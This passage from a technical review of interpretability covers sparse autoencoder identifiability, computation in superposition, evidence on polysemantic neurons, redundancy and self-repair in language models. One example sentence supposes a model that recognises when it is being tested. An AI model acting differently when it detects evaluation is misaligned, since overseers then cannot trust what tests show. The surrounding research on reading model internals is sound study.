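These results all assume that whoever designs the readout knows the feature directions. An evaluator of a trained network usually has only activation vectors, and must work out both the directions and the feature values from them. Many combinations of directions and values can account for the same vectors.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find both the features' directions and their values. Its encoder gives each latent (internal unit) a value, which sets how much of that latent's direction goes into the rebuilt vector. The true feature values are unavailable, so the loss measures how much the rebuilt vector differs from the original. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the latents match the features.

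An autoencoder's latents can fail to match the true features. For example, suppose two features have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an autoencoder has four latents with the directions $(0.71, 0.71)$, $(-0.71, 0.71)$ and their opposites. Each latent's value is the ReLU of the vector's projection onto its direction. Together the latents reconstruct every vector in the plane perfectly, but none of them points along a true feature direction.

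Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this ambiguity is general. They assume that features are rare enough to occur mostly alone. The loss is then zero whenever the model correctly rebuilds each feature's contribution, and many solutions do so if there are more latents than features. On synthetic data with known features, they found a model whose loss was almost zero but whose latents matched none of the true features.

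Training can also get stuck at a poor solution. In one example, two features have perpendicular directions and there are two latents, enough for one each. One latent responds equally to both features, and the other never activates. The model reconstructs either feature as $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is wrong, but the gradient of the loss is zero, so ordinary gradient descent would make no further progress.

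The loss that Tang and colleagues analyse measures only reconstruction, but many sparse autoencoders also penalise the total activity of their latents. This penalty would rule out the rotated solution above. When only the first feature is active, with value 1, that solution uses two latents at 0.71 each, a total of 1.41, while the true direction needs a single latent at 1. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves a stronger result about efficient dictionaries, defined as those that no other dictionary can beat on size or on the number of features used per input without doing worse on the other. If the feature directions are well behaved and the data include a rich enough range of feature combinations, any efficient dictionary other than the true one must sometimes use at least twice as many features as the true one to describe an input. Sparsity can therefore provide evidence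 that a method has found the right directions, if the data are varied enough.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested in every recorded conversation that contains a multiple-choice question, and in no others. A single latent could then represent both properties, and more data of the same kind would not help separate them.

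An autoencoder can find the right feature directions and still return the wrong values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies autoencoders that use the same weights to encode and decode, with no bias and no activity penalty. It shows that if the features are stored in antipodal pairs or polygons, the true directions are among the best solutions. In one example with three features, the first has a dimension to itself and the other two share one as an antipodal pair. Even with the true directions, values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 come back as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which was the strongest, appears weaker than the first.

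No readout could do better here, although Cui and colleagues present this as a failure of the autoencoder. The values $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$ and $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$ produce the same vector, and the autoencoder returns the sparser pattern. Another of their examples does show a weakness of the autoencoder. When three features in the triangle arrangement have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, it returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The original values can't be recovered because $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ gives the same vector, but basis pursuit restricted to non-negative values would at least have found that alternative.

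They also prove that the best solution returns the correct values when no two directions have a positive overlap and features are so rare that almost no input has two at once. If there are exactly as many latents as features, that solution is also unique apart from the order of the latents. Text seems unlikely to meet the rarity condition, since a sentence normally has a topic, a tone and a language at once. Shi and colleagues mention other positive results, each with its own assumptions about how the data arise.

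Outside information makes features easier to recover. Tang and colleagues propose "feature anchoring", which constrains some latents to known directions, and report substantially better recovery on synthetic data and on real networks. The method requires knowing a few of the features beforehand. Finding a named property with labelled examples is therefore easier than discovering an unnamed one, at least if the labels separate that property from whatever usually accompanies it.

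### Storing a feature and computing one

A network also has to compute new features from the stored ones, and this can take much more width than storing the results. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) compares the two for Boolean features when only a few are active at once. Storing $d'$ such features takes a width of about $\log d'$. If the constant factor is one, a million features need a width of about 14.

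The analysis of the resources needed for computing covers families of tasks. One family consists of all the ways to rearrange a list of features. In another, the network receives a list of pairs of features and must report, in the order given, whether both members of each pair are active (their logical AND). A single architecture must be able to perform any task in the family, and its parameters determine which one it performs.

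The lower bound comes from counting. Parameters that take up $B$ bits can specify at most $2^B$ different behaviours. There are $1{,}000{,}000!$ ways to rearrange a million features, so to be able to specify any of them, the parameters must hold at least 18.5 million bits. If they form one square layer with one bit per weight, its width must be about 4,300. More layers or more bits per weight reduce this width by a constant factor. In general, computing $d'$ outputs requires a width of at least about $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$. A network of width $m$ can therefore compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ features, although it could store exponentially many.

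The bound still holds if the network errs on a fixed fraction, less than half, of the inputs used in the proof. It assumes a fixed number of bits per parameter, a fixed number of square layers, and outputs in a prescribed order. The bounds are weaker if the order doesn't matter. The result applies to whole families of tasks, and a network that performs only one of them may be much smaller. For example, leaving the list in its original order requires no computation.

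Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the lower bound, with a width of about $\sqrt{d'}\log d'$. In its simplest form, it gives each AND its own random set of neurons. Each of the two input features adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and the bias subtracts 1. After the ReLU, these neurons output 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. Sets for different ANDs overlap and interfere with each other, so the network averages over each set to suppress the interference, then compresses the results for the next layer. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found the same technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way. The construction handles two active inputs at a time, and its width grows exponentially with the number of active inputs, which limits how well it applies to language models.

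Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe a network that computes the AND of every pair of $d$ features, about $d^2/2$ outputs, with a width of roughly $\sqrt d$. Shi and colleagues explain that this does not break the lower bound because the task is different. The network always computes the same complete set of pairs, and whoever reads the result chooses the pair, so the parameters do not have to specify which pairs to compute or in what order. The formulas also hide large factors. If the inputs have a neuron each, the required width grows only as $\log^8 d$, but Shi and colleagues note that this is already about 25 billion for a million features.

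### What a random network makes readable

Hänni and colleagues also prove that these ANDs can be read from an untrained network. Their proof covers one layer of ReLU neurons with random weights and no bias, where only a few inputs are active at once. If the layer is wide enough, a linear readout can recover the AND of any pair of inputs to within an error of $\varepsilon$. The required width grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors.

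An example with two inputs and four neurons shows why. The neurons weight the inputs by $(1, 1)$, $(-1, -1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The readout adds the outputs of the first two neurons, subtracts the outputs of the last two, and halves the result.

| Active inputs | $(1, 1)$ | $(-1, -1)$ | $(1, -1)$ | $(-1, 1)$ | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
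| Second only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout is exactly the AND of a pair of inputs. In a wide random layer, each of the four sign patterns for any given pair occurs in about a quarter of the neurons. Other active inputs add noise, which shrinks when the readout averages over many neurons.

Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain a 2024 finding by Marks that linear probes on language models can detect the XOR of arbitrary pairs of properties (whether exactly one of the two holds). The finding is puzzling because it is hard to see why a model would have a use for most of these combinations. XOR is the sum of the two features minus twice their AND, so a layer that makes all three readable also makes the XOR readable.

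The theorem builds its readout from the layer's weights. A probe trained on limited data might not find the same readout, so some combinations may be hard to detect in practice. A probe that does detect a combination may have found a by-product of random mixing that the later layers don't use. Hänni and colleagues conclude that even a direction explaining 80% of a concept's variance may be weak evidence that the model uses the concept, and they apply the same caution to features found by sparse autoencoders.

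## Do trained networks really store features in superposition?

Researchers who build a toy model know its features in advance, so they can check directly whether the features' directions overlap and whether a readout recovers their values. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so the evidence for superposition there is indirect, and it is stronger for some parts of the network than for others.

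### Compound words in small language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) gave some of the clearest early evidence of superposition in trained networks. They studied seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using sparse probes, which are linear classifiers restricted to a few neurons. They trained one set of probes to detect 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. A language model receives such a phrase as separate tokens, so it must somehow represent that they belong together.

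Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons in the early layers that distinguished a two-word compound almost perfectly from other word pairs containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a great many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

Three neurons in the same layer each responded to "social security" but also to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Those other phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so adding the three outputs separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. Word pairs suit this scheme because only one pair can end at any given token, so two pairs are never active together and can't add to each other's interference.

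The experiment tested only 21 compounds, far fewer than the neurons in a layer, so it did not count more recoverable features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues inferred that features outnumber neurons from the range of phrases each neuron responded to. They also warn that a probe may do better with several neurons for reasons other than superposition, such as when a probe for "athlete" combines neurons that each respond to a single sport. Probes give little insight into causation, and all seven models came from one family. The study also found middle-layer neurons that seemed to respond to only one feature, such as French text.

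Some apparent mixing comes from shared words rather than superposition. A neuron that responds to text about both lenders and riversides may just be responding to the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared neuron overlap between two meanings of one word with overlap between two words that share a meaning. The shared word consistently produced more overlap, in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Shared words can't account for the mixing of "prime factors" and "International Coven", which have no word in common, but the result suggests that standard measures of neuron overlap overstate superposition.

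### Loss and model width

The loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition partly explains this. If we rotate two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions so that the first lies along an axis, their dot product is a single entry of the second. The squares of that vector's $m$ entries add up to 1, so the squared dot product averages $1/m$. If a model stores all its features along such directions, and its loss comes mainly from the squared interference between them, doubling the width $m$ should halve the loss.

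Liu and colleagues tested this in a toy model whose features differed in frequency. When the model stored only the most common features, the loss depended on how often the features it dropped occurred. When it stored nearly all the features with overlap, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ unless the frequencies were very unequal.

For real models, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They examined the output head, the final matrix that turns a residual stream vector into a score for every possible next token. In four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), the mean squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as $1/m$. They then fitted the loss with

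$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the part that does not depend on model size. The fitted exponent $\alpha$ was $0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted 1. Token frequencies in the data would have led to a much smaller exponent if the models had simply dropped rare tokens.

Some token directions in the output head must overlap when the vocabulary is larger than the network's width. Llama 3 8B, for example, has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Measurements of this overlap do not cover abstract features in the middle of the network, such as an intention or a tone.

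The exponent doesn't establish the cause either. Wider models in these families are also deeper, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from processing in the layers falls at a similar rate. They also cite a rival model based on redundancy, in which many parts of a network do the same task with independent noise and a wider network averages over more of them. This model also predicts a loss proportional to $1/m$, but they argue that it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. A better test would be to vary the interference in a language model while holding its size fixed, and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

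### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Overlapping directions could make this possible, because small changes to many apparently unrelated properties can each interfere slightly with how the model reads one feature, and together they may change its answer.

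*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in small classifiers of controlled width. When every class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and they closely matched the pattern expected from the overlaps between features. The paper also tested image classifiers with a narrow layer inserted before the output. With ten classes, the correlation between the overlaps and the structure of the attacks was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

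Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also conclude from toy models and the image classifier ResNet18 that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues stress that overlap is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. A network can be easy to attack for other reasons, so neither study's findings make vulnerability a test for superposition.

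### The case that neurons are already legible

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons have understandable functions and that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of that evidence.

The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an early image model. A feature for cars in one layer appeared to spread across several dog neurons in the next, apparently stored there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed interpretable. When Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100%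 of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, but they did not combine unrelated things. The broader categories are consistent with the theory, because the toy model of Elhage and colleagues also merged correlated features when it lacked room to store them separately. The absence of unrelated mixtures is harder to reconcile with the theory.

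The main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

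Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixture as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning grows by small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An observer who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary.

The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as related. A standard loose enough to count "iy" and "do it yourself" as related might also count many pairs of meanings that share a neuron by accident. A useful control would be to swap offshoots between neurons and see whether judges could pick out the real combinations. Watching a neuron's meaning grow during training gives better evidence, because it doesn't rely on finding a connection afterwards.

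People also find patterns easily. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the inputs that most strongly activated random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as the top inputs for real neurons. Looking only at the strongest activations can also make a neuron seem to respond to just one thing. When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of the neuron that responded to "prime factors" were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

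Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single job depends on the threshold below which activations are ignored, and that including weak activations mostly adds related meanings. Ignoring them could hide superposition, because small overlaps between features produce weak activations. Cammarata leaves a fuller account, including results for models with trillions of parameters, to a companion paper.

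### What legible neurons imply about the residual stream

The residual stream could hold features in superposition even if every neuron represented exactly one feature. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the neuron's output. Pythia 6.9B, the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has about 524,000 neurons and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 128 neurons per dimension.

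A single layer of that model has 16,384 neurons, four times the width of the residual stream. If their output vectors all have length 1, the overlap bound given earlier implies that one vector's squared dot products with all the others add up to at least 3 on average. If each neuron detects a different property and later layers can still tell those properties apart, the stream represents more features than it has dimensions, which is superposition.

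Later layers might not need all those distinctions. A hundred neurons could detect a hundred different phrases and all write the same vector to the residual stream, because each phrase makes the same next word more likely. The stream would then carry one feature instead of a hundred. So interpretable neurons make it likely that features overlap in the stream, but they don't show how many features can be recovered from it.

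The residual stream also lacks the special axes that neurons have, so findings about neurons may not apply to it. Cammarata could be right about neurons even if features interfere in the residual stream, which Anthropic's emotion probes, for example, read. Legible neurons would give evaluators a reason to examine neurons directly.

### Mixed neurons in networks with room to spare

Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that training can also produce polysemantic neurons when the layer is wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. As Shi and colleagues summarise the mechanism, random initial weights connect some features slightly more strongly to one neuron than to others. If two features start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, training can strengthen both connections, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can keep both features on that neuron.

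Such accidents need not be rare. Suppose each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so about five pairs will share a neuron even though at least 900 neurons are unused.

If the two features push their shared neuron in opposite directions, they form an antipodal pair, which a ReLU can read when only one feature is active. Shi and colleagues' definition counts this as superposition, but the older definition does not, because the layer still has more dimensions than features. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from each possible cause.

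### Features that lie on curves

Some concepts are represented neither by single neurons nor by many independent straight directions. The best-known example is the circle for the days of the week, mentioned earlier. Engels and colleagues (2025) found it in language models and showed that moving a model's representation to a different point on the circle changed the model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. This is evidence that the models use the circle to answer such questions.

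The circle also shows that whether a representation counts as superposition can depend on how features are counted. If each day is a feature, seven features overlap in two dimensions, which looks like superposition. The directions for neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.62, but a readout that picks the largest projection still identifies the day correctly as long as only one day is active. "Day of the week" could equally be a single feature whose value is a point on a circle. In that case, one feature uses two dimensions and there is no superposition.

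Quantities can lie on curves too. Gurnee et al. (2026) examined how a Claude model decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model keeps track of how many characters the current line contains and represents this count as a position along a curve in the residual stream.

If the counts lie along a suitable curve, their projection onto a direction can peak at a chosen count, so a later neuron can respond to counts near 40 and ignore both 20 and 60. A straight line would not allow this, because any linear readout could only rise or fall steadily from one end to the other. A method that assumes straight, independent directions may describe the curve as a long list of overlapping features, one for each range of counts, which would inflate the number of features and hide the fact that they form a single quantity.

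### Computing with shared neurons

A separate dispute concerns computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Three papers cover most of this dispute, and Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on 100 rarely active inputs with values between −1 and 1. For each input $x_i$, the network had to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons, so the neurons only had to supply the 100 ReLU terms. A simple strategy is to give 50 inputs one neuron each and ignore the others. The mean squared error on an ignored input is 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083.

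The trained network had a lower loss than this. Braun and colleagues called the result "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network placed the 100 inputs along fixed random directions in a residual stream of width 1,000. These directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so the residual connection returns each input plus a small mixture of the others. To reach the target, the neurons have to cancel that mixture as well as compute the ReLUs. The task is equivalent to training a network without a residual connection to output

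$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixture by setting $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixture also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it. Scaling up the entries of a random mixture lowered the loss until a typical entry reached about 0.03. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain how the network exploits the mixture, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that the original advantage came from computing all 100 ReLUs.

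Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Each input was active 2% of the time. The network again learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50 when trained on the squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Other exponents between 2.5 and 8 had the same effect.

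The exponent can determine whether ignoring a function or sharing neurons is better. Suppose that ignoring the function causes one error of 1, while sharing neurons causes ten errors of 0.4. The squared errors total 1 for ignoring and 1.6 for sharing, so ignoring is better. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and about 0.26, so sharing is better.

In this network, each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights read each feature mainly from the neurons in its set. To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that one feature produced and assigned them to the neurons in another feature's set. For every pair of features with sets of equal size, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature.

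They also rebuilt the network from the list of sets and only three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for all other neurons, and an overall scale for the output. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network, while ignoring half the functions gave about 28 times the trained network's loss. The account is therefore nearly complete, although the trained network systematically gives outputs that are too small, which limits the interference that active features cause elsewhere.

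In the storage models described earlier, squared error was enough to produce sharing. A plausible reason for the difference is that those models applied a ReLU to their final outputs, which removed negative interference. The network here has no ReLU after its output weights, so all the interference counts towards the loss.

These results show that ordinary gradient training can find computation in superposition, at least in a one-layer network with an unusual loss. Language models are trained with a different loss and have many layers, through which interference could accumulate. The theoretical networks of Hänni and colleagues include extra layers to correct the resulting errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that perturbed large language models and found evidence of error correction for specific features. A deep network computing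 in superposition would need such correction, but a model might also suppress small disturbances for other reasons.

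## Where do networks keep several copies of the same information?

Networks can keep copies of the same information in the neurons of one layer, in successive layers, and in components that take over when others fail. Because of these copies, deleting a component can be a misleading way to judge it.

### Ten noisy copies

Suppose a feature $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each of ten neurons outputs $z$ plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. A readout averages these outputs and takes the sign. With $n$ such neurons, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt n$, so the readout is correct with probability $\Phi(\sqrt n/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

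| Copies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 9 | 93% |
| 10 | 94% |

Deleting any one of the ten neurons lowers accuracy only from 94% to 93%, even though each neuron on its own would give 69%, against 50% for guessing. An experimenter who tests the neurons by deleting them one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that all ten are unimportant.

Averaging helps this much only if the errors are independent. If half of each neuron's noise variance comes from a source that all the neurons share, ten copies give 75%, and adding more copies never gives more than about 76%. Copies in a real network probably share errors, since the network computes them from the same input.

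*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B. Six neurons, each in a different layer, make the model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them has almost no effect, but removing several starts to disrupt the prediction. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. Removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. Shilov and colleagues call the six neurons' behavior "redundant voting". It differs from the ten copies in that neurons in later layers can respond to the output of earlier ones.

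### Neurons in one layer

Much of the evidence on redundant neurons comes from older and smaller models. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied BERT and XLNet. They counted every entry of every layer's output vector as a neuron, which gives 9,984 in BERT. They grouped neurons whose activations rose and fell together over about 44,000 tokens, then kept one random neuron from each group. Classifiers trained on the remaining neurons matched the original average accuracy on eleven language tasks, even with 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's removed.

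Most of the discarded neurons were probably not strict copies. The grouping behind these figures allowed correlations as low as about 0.3, at which two neurons share only 9% of their variance. The result mainly shows that the tasks needed few neurons. When the grouping was much stricter, about 95% of the groups lay within one layer or neighbouring layers.

Dalvi and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of neurons that kept at least 97% of the performance on each task. In BERT, this ranged from 10 neurons for deciding whether two questions were duplicates to 750 for splitting sentences into phrases. The neurons left out include irrelevant ones as well as copies. For the sentence-level tasks, Dalvi and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the task, which may have concentrated the relevant information in a few neurons. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) likewise found that BERT keeps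 its performance when most dimensions are removed, but left GPT-style models to future work.

Selecting the best neurons shows that some small set is enough for a task. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Vedant Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested whether a random set would also be enough. They trained linear probes on random subsets of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. A random 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a test with ten kinds of object. The share of neurons needed depends heavily on the task. To keep 90% of the full layer's performance, a probe needed about 10% of the neurons for CIFAR10, 50% for a similar test with 100 classes, and 80% for telling 102 kinds of flower apart.

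A probe can work on a random subset of neurons even if no neuron duplicates another. Suppose each of 100 neurons holds a different mixture of two quantities, such as $a + 2b$ or $3a - b$. Almost any two of the neurons are enough to recover both $a$ and $b$, so the other 98 are redundant. The measurements fit this explanation. Random subsets of more than about 20% of the layer did about as well as the same number of principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). There was also less redundancy in narrower layers. In a version of the network with only eight neurons in that layer, probes needed over 90% of the layer.

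The strength of dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, made almost no difference to this redundancy, although dropout might be expected to increase it. Vedant Nanda and colleagues suggest that diffuse redundancy may be inevitable in a wide enough layer.

### How copies fit alongside superposition

Spreading one feature over many neurons uses only one direction, so copies need not crowd out other features, as the shared-neuron code described earlier shows. A calculation shows how much protection the spread gives. Let a layer have 1,000 neurons, and give each feature a random direction whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{1000}$. If a feature is active at strength 1 along with 20 others, projecting onto its direction returns 1 with a typical interference of

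$$\sqrt{20/1000} \approx 0.14.$$

Deleting 500 neurons at random reduces the signal to 0.5 and the typical interference to 0.10, so the ratio of signal to interference drops only from 7 to 5. As with the noisy copies, the ratio grows with the square root of the number of neurons. The random spread that lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons therefore also protects those features against the loss of neurons.

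A low intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how nearby points differ, doesn't rule out superposition. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) compared this number with the width of the embeddings in Pythia models and found that, from the 410-million-parameter model upwards, about 98% of the width was redundant by this measure. At a width of 4,096, that leaves about 80 dimensions. But if each vector combines 20 active features out of a million, small changes to those features' values can move the vector in only 20 independent directions, even though the vectors together may fill the whole space. Removing the dimensions counted as redundant could then merge features that the network represents separately.

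### Copies across layers

A value written to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer changes it. If $h_\ell$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$ and $c_\ell$ is what that layer adds, then the reading along a direction $v$ at layer 20 is

$$v \cdot h_{20} = v \cdot h_5 + v \cdot c_5 + v \cdot c_6 + \dots + v \cdot c_{19}.$$

If layers 5 to 19 write nothing along $v$, the residual stream has the same component along $v$ at layer 20 as at layer 5. A probe can then read the same value at any layer in between, even though no layer copied it. Any error in the value also persists, so agreement between probes on neighbouring layers is weaker evidence than it seems.

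The running sum also automatically makes successive layers resemble each other. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) found that the vectors from the upper half of OLMo-2's layers, 33 for each input, were mostly close to linear combinations of a few of them. That could happen because each layer adds a small amount to a large shared total. Dalvi and colleagues give more direct evidence that particular information persists across layers. They found that for some core linguistic tasks, up to 11 of BERT's 13 layers each performed nearly as well as all the layers combined.

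However, a layer can partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, these additions tended to point in partly opposite directions. Their average cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) was about $-0.2$, and in some cases it reached $-0.4$. Two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions would almost never reach $-0.1$. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the effect.

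Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down to test whether the later layer responds directly to it. Doubling the contribution made the later layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it sometimes made the later layer push in the contribution's original direction instead. They also examined the 50 strongest directions in the earlier contribution. For each unit written along these directions, the later layer's response clustered around two values, $-1$ and about $+0.5$. A value of 1 along one of them therefore tends to become either 0 or about 1.5 after the next layer.

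They suggest, but did not test, that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. If this is right, a probe on a single layer could accurately read a feature that the next layer removes.

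### Backups and released brakes

Deleting a component can also change what the remaining components do. When these changes make up for some of the loss, researchers call it self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts that asked for facts such as which sport an athlete played. They ablated attention layers, which move information between tokens, by replacing a layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

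"The Hydra Effect" compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit, or score, of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and everything downstream is allowed to respond. The total effect should usually be at least as large, because ablation can also disrupt later layers, but for most layers it was smaller. When attention layer 18 was ablated, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP layers (the layers of neurons that alternate with attention layers) also pushed the preferred token's logit down less than they normally do. In the middle of the network, these changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

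This model was trained without dropout, so the earlier explanation that dropout teaches a network to cope with missing parts can't be complete.

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow setting in which to test it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, on a million tokens of ordinary training text. They found self-repair across several model families, but it was incomplete on average. It also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

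Part of the repair comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its output. Removing a head usually shortens the stream's vector, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after ablation, and the head's direct effect changes by $\Delta D$, then with no other response

$$\text{change in logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

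If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 when the head is removed, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% rescaling therefore offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also found small sets of neurons that oppose a head's contribution, and oppose it less when the head is removed. These neurons differed between prompts.

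Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that already exists in the intact model. They studied true-or-false questions in four models, where one or two neurons carried just over half the total effect on the answer. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of that signal from its normal value, 1, through a neutral 0, to the value it would have for the opposite answer, $-1$. The contribution of a downstream component $r$ followed a straight line,

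$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Suppose a component has $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$. It contributes $-2$ in the intact model and $+1$ once the signal is neutral. This change of sign looks like compensation, but the component's response to the signal has not changed. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at strengths left out of the fit.

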